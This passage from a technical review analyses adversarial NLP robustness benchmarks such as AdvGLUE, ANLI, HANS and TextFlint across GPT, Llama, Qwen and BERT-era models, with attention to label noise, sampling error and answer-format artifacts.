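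Results on the smaller tasks are less conclusive. On RTE, GPT-4 leads by 6.9 points with this prompt, or 2.4 standard errors. With a second prompt that describes the task in more detail, the lead shrinks to 2.6 points, less than one standard error.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice among their three prompts made no significant difference to robustness. This seems fair for the averages, since GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by 11 to 14 points with each prompt, but it isn't true of every task. The more detailed prompt cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on the altered QQP items from 82.0% to 56.2%, a bigger change than the gap between the two models. Its accuracy on the unaltered items fell almost as far, so the wording seems to have made the task itself harder for GPT-3.5.

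The best fine-tuned model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard at the time scored 92.7% on ordinary items and 65.8% on altered ones, a drop of 26.9 points. GPT-3.5 dropped by 11.8 points, but it beat the fine-tuned model by only 1.6 points on the altered items. Most of the difference between the two drops came from GPT-3.5's much lower accuracy on ordinary items.

### Attacks rebuilt against open chat models

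AdvGLUE's automatic attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa, so Wang and colleagues also built AdvGLUE++ to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on attacks designed against more similar models. The attack programs need access to a model's probabilities, so the team used three open chat models: Alpaca (7 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion) and StableVicuna (13 billion). Because these models produce text, the attacks tracked the probability of each label word after the prompt and searched for word changes that shifted it.

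GPT-4's average fell from 78.2% on AdvGLUE to 55.6% on the AdvGLUE++ items built against Alpaca, 59.0% on those built against Vicuna and 63.3% on those built against StableVicuna. These averages are not directly comparable, because AdvGLUE++ contains only word-level attacks, which GPT-4 handled better than sentence-level ones in AdvGLUE. The next table therefore compares error rates for word-level attacks alone.

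| Models under attack | GPT-3.5 errors | GPT-4 errors | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT and RoBERTa (AdvGLUE) | 27.5% | 19.8% | 7.7 |
| Alpaca (AdvGLUE++) | 47.8% | 40.5% | 7.3 |
| Vicuna (AdvGLUE++) | 55.6% | 46.8% | 8.8 |
| StableVicuna (AdvGLUE++) | 39.8% | 35.5% | 4.3 |

The rebuilt test was much harder for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 but separated them no better. GPT-4 made roughly twice as many errors on the new attacks as on the old ones, and GPT-3.5 made about one and a half to two times as many. The gap between the two models hardly changed, and it shrank on the StableVicuna items.

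Mislabeled items may also account for some of AdvGLUE++'s extra difficulty. Crowd workers rejected at least half of the AdvGLUE items they saw, but the main text of *DecodingTrust* describes no such check for AdvGLUE++. If similar attacks produced bad items at a similar rate, many of the labels in AdvGLUE++ are wrong.

The results by task fit this suspicion. On the QQP items built against Alpaca, GPT-4 scored 23.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In QQP, swapping a word for a loose synonym can easily turn a matching pair of questions into a non-matching one. In an invented example, "How do I get rid of a cold?" matches "How can I cure a cold?", but changing the second "cold" to "chill" arguably changes the right answer. AdvGLUE's filters also removed a larger share of attacks on QQP, about 96%, than on any other task.

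GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on all three QQP sets in AdvGLUE++, although it trailed by 10 points on QQP in AdvGLUE. One would expect this reversal if the AdvGLUE++ labels were often wrong, because the better model would disagree with them more often. But an effective attack can also push a model below chance, so the reversal doesn't prove that the labels are wrong.

QQP and RTE together account for about 80% of GPT-4's fall on the Alpaca items, nearly 60% on the Vicuna items and almost 90% on the StableVicuna items. GPT-4's SST-2 scores, however, were higher on all three new sets (77 to 85%) than on AdvGLUE (69.9%).

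Some of the more striking figures also rest on very few items. Wang and colleagues report that one attack built against Vicuna succeeded against GPT-3.5 every time on half of MNLI. Other success rates in the same row, such as 76.92% and 81.82%, match 10 out of 13 and 9 out of 11, so the 100% rate may represent only a dozen or so successes.

### Did the old attacks miss because they targeted BERT?

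GPT-4's better scores on AdvGLUE are weak evidence of robustness if the attacks fail on newer models only because they targeted BERT and RoBERTa. The best evidence for this explanation comes from typos. Crowd workers checking AdvGLUE agreed much more about TextBugger's misspellings than about most other automatic edits, so the lack of a human check in AdvGLUE++ should matter least for those items. GPT-4 got 9.4% of AdvGLUE's TextBugger items wrong, no worse than its 12.4% error rate on unaltered items. On AdvGLUE++'s TextBugger items, its error rate was 28 to 35%, depending on which model the attack targeted. Bad labels could still explain some of the increase, but the target probably matters.

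That can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 also seems to be better at the tasks themselves, because it improved greatly on items that no program had tuned against BERT. AdvGLUE includes template-written questions about negation and the order of events, taken from an earlier test called CheckList. Wang and colleagues found that BERT got 16% of them right and DeBERTa 45%. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 got 88%. On a group of template-written inference items about numbers, BERT scored 23%, DeBERTa 52% and GPT-4 71%.

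Some of the old attacks still worked on GPT-4. It got 37% of the items wrong when the attack added a repeated phrase such as "and true is true", and 33% when it added random web addresses or user names. These additions follow fixed rules and don't depend on any model's weaknesses. GPT-4's error rate was 32% on AdvGLUE's sentence-level attacks overall, compared with 20% on the word-level attacks, most of which involve a search against a particular model.

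A researcher would have to attack the same sentences twice, once against BERT and once against an open chat model, apply the same human check to both sets, and test a third model on them to measure the effect of the target alone. *DecodingTrust* changed the target and apparently also left out the human check, so its results can't show how much each change contributed.

### Successive versions of GPT, Llama and Qwen

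The most recent of these studies, *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023), tests whether new versions of a model are more robust than old ones. The expanded journal version (2026) covers 33 models: ten from OpenAI, 13 from Meta's Llama family and ten from Alibaba's Qwen family. Besides AdvGLUE items, the study includes attacks on the instruction, which belong with a later generation of test suites.

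Liu and colleagues define the clean test score as a model's accuracy when both the instruction and the item are unaltered, and the robust test score as its accuracy when at least one is altered. They then calculate a drop rate, (clean − robust) / clean. A fall from 90% to 70% is a performance drop of 20 points but a drop rate of 0.22. A negative drop rate means the model did better with the alterations.

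The table gives drop rates for an unaltered instruction, an AdvGLUE item and no worked examples.

| Model version | SST-2 | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | RTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.385 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.147 | 0.198 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.280 | 0.149 | 0.014 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.286 | −0.078 | 0.009 | 0.135 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 0.260 | −0.062 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.197 |
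| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 0.462 | 0.158 | 0.028 | 0.146 | 0.212 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.297 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.172 | −0.013 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.288 | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.160 | −0.042 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 0.318 | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.122 | −0.078 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.552 | −0.004 | 0.009 | −0.086 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.353 | 0.071 | −0.027 | −0.928 | 0.491 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that upgrades don't reliably improve robustness. The SST-2 results for OpenAI's models support this. GPT-4 lost 29% of its clean accuracy in June 2023, and GPT-4o lost about 30% in November 2024.

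Small differences between versions mean very little, however. The study's data description doesn't specify which part of AdvGLUE it used, but it was probably the public development set, since nobody outside OpenAI could upload GPT-4 to the test server. If a model scores 95% on ordinary SST-2 reviews and 67% on the 148 altered ones, its drop rate is 0.295, with a standard error of about 0.04 from sampling error in the altered score alone. The drop rates of the three GPT-4o versions differ by at most 0.03 on SST-2. On QQP, which has 78 items, all the OpenAI models in the table are within 0.03 of each other, so AdvGLUE can't rank them on that task.

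GPT-4 Turbo's drop rate of 0.462 is too far from the others to be explained by sampling error alone. But something other than the attacks may be responsible, because this version also did badly on unaltered items. With worked examples, it scored 68.5% on unaltered MNLI items, while the three earlier GPT-4 versions scored 84 to 87%.

Much of the variation in this study seems to come from the answer format. Liu and colleagues limited each reply to a single token (a word or piece of a word) and raised the probability of the label words. A GPT-3.5 version from November 2023 classified only 18.9% of ordinary film reviews correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and they found that it often ignored the required format. Another problem is that "not_entailment", a label in RTE and QNLI, is several tokens long.

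The RTE results look like a by-product of this setup. With worked examples in the prompt, all seven versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a drop rate of exactly 0.197, and 11 of the 13 Llama models have exactly −0.246. Models this different would hardly agree to three decimal places if they were judging each item, but giving every item the same label would produce constants like these. If one label were correct for about 55.5% of the clean items and 44.6% of the altered ones, always choosing it would give 0.197, and always choosing the other would give −0.246. The seven OpenAI models were therefore probably not doing the RTE task in this setting, although GPT-4 got 89% of altered RTE items right in *DecodingTrust*.

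Qwen3's results have a similar problem. The 8-billion-parameter model has a drop rate of −0.552 on SST-2, so its accuracy on the altered reviews was 1.552 times its accuracy on ordinary ones. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so its clean score was at most 64%. The limit for the 32-billion-parameter model is 74%. BERT-era classifiers score above 90% on the same kind of review, so these clean scores probably reflect the restricted format more than Qwen3's ability to recognise a favourable review. All ten Qwen models and all 13 Llama models have negative drop rates on SST-2, while all ten OpenAI models have positive ones. The study therefore provides only weak evidence on whether Llama and Qwen became more robust.

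Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training may explain some of the setbacks between versions. To test this, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. The model became better at refusing harmful requests but did worse on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. Because the experiment used a single small model and the same answer format, it shows at most that such a trade-off is possible.

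They also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every week from late January 2024. In mid-February, GPT-3.5's clean scores fell on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI and rose on QQP. OpenAI had redirected the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" to a newer version on 16 February. An AdvGLUE score for a commercial model therefore needs to be reported with the exact model version.

Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, but not when its reply is limited to one token. So none of these studies measures how a reasoning model does on AdvGLUE when it is free to reason, and the newest models they test are GPT-4o and Qwen3. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 with the simplest prompt missed only about 33 of the 422 QQP items and 34 of the 304 RTE items in the hidden test set, and some of those items may be mislabeled. It missed about 430 items on SST-2 and nearly 580 on MNLI, so those two tasks have the most room to separate stronger models,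 including reasoning models, unless the crowd workers themselves were divided on many of the missed items.

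## ANLI, HANS, PAWS and Adversarial SQuAD on the Llama 3 models

Most of AdvGLUE's items are ordinary sentences that a program has damaged. ANLI, HANS and PAWS consist mainly of clean, grammatical text on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to an otherwise normal passage. In 2024, researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 models on these four sets. The largest model has 405 billion parameters and was competitive with GPT-4 at the time. The results varied considerably between sets.

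### How the four sets work

Crowd workers wrote ANLI in three rounds, trying to fool a stronger model in each. After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new examples to the training data for the next model.

| Round | Model under attack | Source of the passages | Average tries per passage | Hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 3.4 | 18.3% |
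| 2 | A group of RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 6.4 | 8.1% |
| 3 | A stronger RoBERTa group | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides | 6.4 | 8.6% |

Two other people checked each successful hypothesis, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. The third round is the hardest. Even after Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all three rounds, it scored 73.8% on the first round's test items but 44.4% on the third's.

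HANS tests for three shortcut rules that a classifier might follow. Each row of the table gives an invented example for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

| Rule | What the classifier assumes | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails anything made up of its words | The plumber thanked the tailor. | The tailor thanked the plumber. |
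| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The nurse believed the pilot lied. | The nurse believed the pilot. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete clause inside it | If the cook left, the baker slept. | The cook left. |

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, the same as a model that guesses. *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the original experiment with BERT and got 52.4% on HANS as a whole. On the lexical-overlap items where the rule fails, BERT scored 9.5%, far below chance, because it usually followed the rule. An overall HANS score near 50% can therefore come from a model that uses the shortcut or from one that hasn't understood the task.

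Results can vary even within a single rule. McCoy and colleagues' BERT got 39% of the lexical-overlap items right when the premise joined two people with "and", but none when the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object.

PAWS, with its scrambled sentence pairs, looks for the same reliance on word overlap in paraphrase detection.

Adversarial SQuAD (Jia and Liang, 2017) adds a distractor to a reading-comprehension passage, a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. In an invented example, the passage says that Marta Lindqvist opened the town's first library, the question asks who opened it, and the distractor says that Peter Holm opened the village's first museum. A model that looks for the sentence most like the question may answer "Peter Holm". The distractor doesn't change the right answer, so a tester can measure how much it lowers a model's performance. The other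 three sets don't allow this measurement.

### Six base models on ANLI and HANS

Developers had largely stopped reporting ANLI and HANS by 2024. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 was the only major language model released with a natural language inference score, and that score covered only part of ANLI. Madaan and colleagues wanted to know whether these tests had become useless or merely unpopular.

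The study tested six base models: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B. It used the 1,200 development items from ANLI's third round, the older inference set SNLI, HANS, MNLI, and αNLI, in which the model picks the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events.

The prompt labeled each possible answer with a letter. The scoring program took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as the model's answer. Every item therefore produced a valid answer, and parsing errors were impossible.

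Without worked examples, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. A single example raised their scores sharply, but gains were small after three or four, and scores levelled off at around ten. One example can hardly teach a model to draw inferences, so the low scores without examples probably reflect confusion about the task more than an inability to reason through it. Running ANLI on a base model without examples would therefore mostly measure whether the model understood the prompt.

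When the models were given examples, ANLI and HANS both separated small models from large ones. Among the Llama models, the 405-billion-parameter version did best, followed by the 70-billion and the 8-billion. The larger Llama and Mistral models easily beat a fine-tuned BERT on ANLI, but none of the six models exceeded 70%. On 1,200 items, a score of 70% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so two models near that level would need to differ by almost 4 points for an unpaired comparison to rule out chance.

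The choice of worked examples is another source of error. Madaan and colleagues picked one random set for each prompt length and kept it fixed, so the scores don't show how much a different set would have changed the results. They found no sign that contamination had raised the scores.

They also trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and tested them at intervals over the first 2 trillion tokens of text. The larger model began to improve on ANLI after 250 billion tokens and passed the fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion. The smaller one never rose above chance on HANS, MNLI or SNLI, so HANS could not have separated it from another weak model that also scored at chance.

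HANS scores also fluctuated more during training than ANLI scores did. Madaan and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how steadily each score rose, with 1 meaning that every checkpoint beat the one before. For the 70-billion-parameter model it was 0.67 on ANLI and 0.57 on HANS, and for the smaller model it was only 0.32 on HANS. Although HANS has 25 times as many items as ANLI's third round, they come from just 30 templates, so a model that starts answering one template differently can gain or lose up to a thousand items at once.

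### Forty mistakes and the labels behind them

The best scores on some of the older inference tests reached 80 to 90%, which leaves much less room for improvement. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found that all 40 were open to interpretation to some degree.

They could compare their impressions with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each of more than 4,500 items, about 1,500 each from MNLI, SNLI and αNLI. One MNLI premise says that you could annex Cuba but that "they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is "contradiction", so Llama's answer of "neutral" was scored as wrong, although 31 of the 100 people also chose it. On another item, 66 people chose Llama's answer and 32 chose the official label.

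A model can also get credit on a disputed item for an answer that isn't clearly right. Llama matched the official label by calling one pair a contradiction, but 48 people called it an entailment and only 40 a contradiction.

The sample has only 40 items, so even if none was a clear error, clear errors could still make up as much as 7% of the model's mistakes. The examples that Madaan and colleagues print all come from ChaosNLI, whose MNLI items are much harder for models than MNLI as a whole. If the other items also came from ChaosNLI, the sample may overrepresent disputed cases.

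Disputed labels limit the score that a sensible model can reach. When Madaan and colleagues replaced the official labels with the majority choice of the 100 people, 32% of the labels changed on the MNLI items, 25% on SNLI and 11% on αNLI. Someone who always gave the majority answer would therefore score only 89% on the αNLI items by the official labels. Llama 3.1 70B scored 86.4% on αNLI and Llama 3.1 405B scored 85.5%, both close to 89%, which may be why αNLI could no longer separate them.

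A model can exceed these limits only by matching the official label where most people disagree with it. It might do so by learning the original annotators' habits or memorising the answers, neither of which would make it better at inference.

Changing the labels also changes which models the test can separate. The table shows accuracy on ChaosNLI's MNLI items.

| Base model | Official labels | Majority labels |
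| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 | 67.0 |

Llama 405B leads Llama 70B by 6.4 points on the official labels, or about 3.6 standard errors, but by only 2.1 points on the majority labels, which could easily be due to chance. Switching from the official to the majority labels widens the gap between the 8-billion and 70-billion models from 8.2 to 16.6 points, and turns Mixtral 8x7B's 4.1-point lead over the much smaller Mistral 7B into a 1.7-point deficit. The majority labels are better evidence of what the sentences mean because 100 people chose them, so the 6.4-point lead may be partly due to quirks in the official labels.

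The scores also depend on how much people disagree about the right label. Llama 405B was often close to perfect on items where nearly everyone chose the same label, and its accuracy fell steadily as agreement declined. Undisputed items therefore do little to separate models of that strength. The disputed ones still produce differences, but it is hard to tell from them which model is better.

*EVADE* (2025) distinguishes disagreements caused by annotation errors from those in which several labels are reasonable. A test builder can correct the errors, which raises the highest score a model can reach. But if people are split over whether disliking annexation makes it a bad idea, relabelling can't produce a single right answer, and the builder has to drop the item or score it differently.

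Madaan and colleagues also scored the models by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the possible labels with the shares of people who had chosen them. Larger models came closer to the human split, but all the models were much further from it than two groups of people are from each other. This measure may therefore separate models when accuracy no longer does. But it requires label probabilities, so a tester couldn't apply it to a service that returns only text.

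### How much of ANLI's missing 30% is bad labels?

ChaosNLI doesn't include ANLI, so the 70% ceiling on ANLI needs separate evidence. There is some reason to suspect ANLI's labels, because a hypothesis enters the test data when a model's prediction differs from the writer's label, which is more likely when the label is doubtful. In the third round, the prediction differed on 17.5% of the hypotheses, and other people confirmed the writer's label for only about half of those. Nie and colleagues discarded the rest, but a hypothesis could stay in even if one of its three checkers rejected the label, as happened with one of the examples they print.

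The best check on the surviving items is in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020). An expert with ten years' experience in inference and linguistics spent several hundred hours on all 3,200 development items, recording the kinds of reasoning each requires. The expert disagreed with the official label on 3.3% of the items in the first round, 2.5% in the second and 2.2% in the third. The last figure is about 26 of the 1,200 items that Madaan and colleagues used. Wrong labels alone would therefore limit a perfect model to about 98%, so they can't explain why Llama 405B stayed at or below 70%.

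The expert marked ambiguous items separately, and these lower the limit further. Some became ambiguous over time. In one item, the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The passage describes a 2004 film and the 1978 original with the same title, so workers labelled the pair "entailment" in 2019. The two films are now 48 and 22 years old, and a model that works out their ages from today's date would get the item wrong. A tester could avoid this by stating in the prompt that the year is 2019.

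HANS should have fewer disputes of this kind. McCoy and colleagues found it hard to tell whether many of their non-entailments were contradictions or neutral, so they merged the two labels. The remaining distinction, between entailment and non-entailment, depends mostly on grammar. For example, "The tailor thanked the plumber" does not entail "The plumber thanked the tailor." A model that understands the sentences should be able to score close to 100%, so a mediocre HANS score is easier to interpret than a mediocre ANLI score.

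### Adversarial and ordinary scores on Llama 3

When Meta released Llama 3, it plotted the scores of the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on adversarial test sets against their scores on ordinary test sets for the same kind of task, both before and after training them to follow instructions.

| Task | Ordinary set | Adversarial sets | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase detection | QQP | PAWS | No visible loss |
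| Reading comprehension | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD, Dynabench SQuAD | Much lower adversarial scores |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems | Much lower adversarial scores |

The PAWS result is a big change from BERT's 33%. It fits what Weber and colleagues found a year earlier with the first LLaMA models, which they prompted rather than fine-tuned on QQP.

Reading comprehension and mathematics look different. Instruction training did little to change the pattern. Distractor sentences may remain a problem for longer than scrambled words because they don't rely on a habit learned from one training set. Any model that has to find an answer in a passage can pick the wrong sentence. GPT-4 had a related weakness on AdvGLUE, where added phrases and web addresses still caused errors on about a third of the items.

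Some of the gap in reading comprehension may have other causes. People wrote the Dynabench questions to fool a model, as they did for ANLI, so they may be harder even for a model that takes no shortcuts. Grading can also matter. Weber and colleagues point out that SQuAD accepts any of three reference answers, while a similar adversarial set accepts only one. A model that phrases its answer slightly differently is more likely to lose marks on the adversarial set.

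The paraphrase comparison has the reverse problem. If QQP has more disputed labels than PAWS, a model's QQP score will be artificially low, and the model can score the same on both even if reordered words still cause some mistakes on PAWS.

PAWS can still separate models that score as well on it as on QQP. If one model scores 90% on both tests and another scores 80% on both, neither shows a drop, but PAWS separates them easily. Conversely, two models that each lose 15 points to distractors may be impossible to tell apart on Adversarial SQuAD. The 70- and 405-billion-parameter base models both scored 81.8% on ordinary SQuAD. The adversarial version would be worth running on such a pair if it could separate them, but the average drop doesn't show whether it can.

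### Instruction-tuned models in 2025 and 2026

Even the two Llama models closest in size differ by a factor of almost six, while rival frontier models are usually much closer in ability. Madaan and colleagues also tested Mistral models, but the most evenly matched pair from different families, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3.1 70B, doesn't show a clear difference. Their order on the MNLI items reverses when the labels change, and chance could explain either lead.

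Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) provide a closer comparison of rival models in *The ROI of Small Examples*. They ran ANLI's third round on a small and a larger instruction-tuned model from each of the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families. None of these is a frontier model. They wanted to know whether a prompt of limited length should contain a few long examples or many short ones. The scores are macro-F1, which balances false alarms and misses for each of the three labels and averages the results.

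| Model | No examples | Best result with examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |

ANLI still separates the larger models from the smaller ones, by at least 13 points without examples and more than 10 with them. It can't rank the three larger models, because they are within 1.5 points of each other without examples and their order reverses with the best examples. Gemma's 3-point lead over Phi-4 in the last column is only about 1.5 standard errors if the test had 1,200 items. That column also uses each model's best result from several prompts, which favours whichever model had the luckiest prompt.

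The test may have used fewer than 1,200 items. All six zero-shot scores are multiples of 0.5, which accuracy on 200 items would always produce and macro-F1 on 1,200 items would be very unlikely to. With 200 items, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about ±7 points, and the three larger models would be even harder to tell apart.

Examples in the prompt helped these models by 2 to 7 points, much less than they helped the base models. Instruction training had presumably already taught them to recognise the task. The choice of examples still mattered, as Gemma 3 27B scored 62.9 with the shortest examples and 66.8 with somewhat longer ones. A difference of about 4 points between two models on ANLI could therefore come from the prompt alone.

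The effect was much larger in reading comprehension. Perez and colleagues also used *Beat the AI*, a set of questions people wrote to defeat question-answering systems. Without examples, Phi-4 scored 42.4 and the smaller Phi-4-mini scored 44.0. With about 50 short examples each, Phi-4 rose to 66.0 and Phi-4-mini to 58.0. Answers are scored by their word overlap with a reference answer, so a model that replies in full sentences loses marks until the examples show it how brief to be. Some of the low scores that chat models get on adversarial reading tests may therefore have little to do with the adversarial questions.

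There are fewer results for HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) ran it on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B with Madaan and colleagues' prompts, and the model scored 52.3%. This is almost the same as the overall score in *UNMASK* for BERT, which was following a rule, but Gemma may have been guessing. Checking this would require separate scores for the items where the rules work and the items where they fail.

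Word overlap still seems to affect larger models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on several inference sets and found that it did best on those whose premises and hypotheses were most alike. Those sets may also have been easier in other ways. HANS would be a better test of the effect of overlap because it balances items where overlap points to the right answer with items where it doesn't.

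### What a chance to reason could change

Madaan and colleagues' base models had to answer with a letter immediately. Many ANLI items take several steps to solve, such as the one about the ages of the two *Toolbox Murders* films. Williams and colleagues found that 40.8% of the first round's development items depend on numbers. A reasoning model might do much better on these because it can write out the arithmetic before it answers. In the third round, only 20.3% of the items depend on numbers, while 63.9% require outside facts or a judgement about what is plausible (an item can do both). Writing out the steps may help less when an item depends on what a reader would take for granted.

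Reasoning could even lower a model's score on disputed items. A model that reasons carefully about the item on the annexation of Cuba may answer "neutral", because an unpopular act can still be a great idea. That answer is defensible but counts as wrong under the official label. If several reasoning models solve nearly all the undisputed items in ANLI, the differences between their scores will come mostly from the disputed ones. To compare these models, a tester could collect 100 labels for each third-round item, as ChaosNLI did for MNLI, and report scores separately for the items on which people agree.

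## TextFlint's transformations on GPT-3.5 and similar noise on 2026 models

A perturbation library may stay useful longer than a fixed set such as AdvGLUE or ANLI, because testers can replace seed data that has become too easy. Work with TextFlint partly tests this idea. Researchers at Fudan University ran the library on BERT-era classifiers in 2021 and on GPT-3.5 in 2023, and a 2026 study applied similar noise to much newer models.

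### General and task-specific transformations

TextFlint has 20 general transformations, which suit many kinds of task, and 60 task-specific ones. The table shows both kinds applied to a review that Gui and colleagues use as an example (the keyboard version is invented). The model has to give the reviewer's opinion of the burgers and ignore everything else.

| Transformation | Text | Opinion of the burgers |
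| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries | Positive |
| Keyboard slips (general) | Tasty burgwrs, and crispy friea | Positive |
| Reverse the target (task-specific) | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries | Negative |
| Reverse the non-target (task-specific) | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries | Positive |

Only the reversed target changes the right answer, so on that transformation a high consistency score would be a bad sign.

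In 2021 the task-specific transformations lowered scores far more. Gui and colleagues tested ten classifiers on restaurant reviews, and reversing the sentiment about the target cut their average accuracy from 86.8% to 31.2%. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 37.2%. They also tested ten models on named-entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, places and organisations. It is usually measured by F1, which penalises both missed names and false alarms. Misspelling the names lowered the average F1 from 91.8 to 82.7, while replacing them with names of a different type lowered it from 91.1 to 44.3.

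To check the quality of the edits, Gui and colleagues had three native speakers rate 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each transformation and task, scoring each text from 1 to 5 for plausibility and grammar. Simulated scanning errors, for instance, lowered the grammar score of the review texts from 4.15 to 3.12. The raters didn't judge whether the labels were still correct, so the ratings can rule out gibberish but not wrong labels.

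### GPT-3.5 against BERT

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, tested text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 model that scored below ChatGPT on AdvGLUE, with 66 of TextFlint's transformations. They used 21 datasets covering nine tasks and about 116,000 items, but ran five of the datasets only in their original form. For each dataset, they averaged the results from the three prompts that worked best.

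The table shows GPT-3.5's scores with three worked examples in the prompt, next to a fine-tuned BERT's. GPT-3.5 did better on the altered items in the first three rows and worse in the rest. Scores are F1 for reading comprehension, named entities and relation extraction (identifying how two entities in a sentence are related), and accuracy for the other rows.

| Task and transformation | GPT-3.5 clean | GPT-3.5 altered | Drop | BERT clean | BERT altered | Drop |
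| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD), distractor sentence | 89.6 | 68.0 | 21.6 | 87.1 | 32.5 | 54.6 |
| Restaurant reviews, reversed target | 92.5 | 70.7 | 21.8 | 90.4 | 38.7 | 51.7 |
| Inference (MNLI), antonyms | 98.7 | 82.4 | 16.3 | 91.5 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Inference (MNLI), added sentence | 72.1 | 41.0 | 31.1 | 84.4 | 55.3 | 29.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), added summary of a person | 86.2 | 82.9 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 94.4 | 0.9 |
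| Named entities (CoNLL), misspelled names | 61.1 | 49.6 | 11.5 | 92.2 | 85.0 | 7.2 |
| Relation extraction (Tacred), added clause | 22.0 | 20.9 | 1.1 | 68.0 | 50.9 | 17.1 |

(The film-review row uses a larger BERT.)

On SQuAD, GPT-3.5 handled distractors better than all seven fine-tuned models in the comparison, the best of which scored 57.5. But on MNLI, the added sentence left GPT-3.5 not far above the 33% expected from guessing, while ALBERT, a fine-tuned relative of BERT, still scored 79.7%. On relation extraction, GPT-3.5 lost only 1.1 points, but its score was very low to begin with.

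In their summary, Chen and colleagues report drops of up to 35.74% in inference and 43.59% in sentiment analysis. The inference figure comes from one half of MNLI, where adding a sentence lowered accuracy from 73.66% to 37.92%. The large sentiment drops occurred only when GPT-3.5 had to judge one aspect of a review, such as the burgers. Its accuracy barely fell on whole film reviews.

### Altered items that all have the same answer

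Some of GPT-3.5's best results don't show much understanding. One transformation takes two sentences that mean the same thing and changes a number in one of them, so that their meanings differ. On MRPC, a paraphrase detection dataset, BERT got 91.1% of the original pairs right and none of the altered ones, which suggests that it answered "same meaning" nearly every time. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 68.0% on the original pairs to 97.5% on the altered ones, a gain of 29.5 points.

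Chen and colleagues point out that in tests of this type, all the original items can have one label and all the altered items the other. A model that tends to answer "different meaning" will therefore do badly on the originals and very well on the altered pairs, whether or not it takes the number into account. The older text-davinci-001 scored 98.4% on the altered pairs, slightly more than text-davinci-003, although it got only 53.8% on MRPC as a whole.

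Much the same happened on SNLI. When the numbers in the items were changed, text-davinci-001 rose from about 45% to 87.9%, while text-davinci-003 fell from about 72% to 67.3%. Ranking the models by accuracy on the altered items would put the much weaker model first. A tester can prevent this by mixing in altered pairs whose label stays the same.

### Answers in the wrong format

A model can also lose points by giving an answer the prompt doesn't allow. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often called film reviews "neutral" when the prompt allowed only "positive" or "negative", and did so more often as they added examples. Without examples, it scored about 91.5% both on the original reviews and on reviews with an added film summary. With three examples, it scored 85.7% and 84.6%. Answers in the wrong format therefore lowered accuracy on the original reviews by about 6 points, while the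 added summaries lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

Format errors can also hide a loss of robustness. When a distractor was present, GPT-3.5's F1 on SQuAD fell by about 11 points without examples (from 66.8 to 55.6) and by nearly 22 with three examples (from 89.6 to 68.0). The examples raised the score with the distractor by more than 12 points, so they didn't make the model more fragile. They raised the clean score even more, probably by showing the model how brief its answers should be, as they did for Phi-4 on a similar test.

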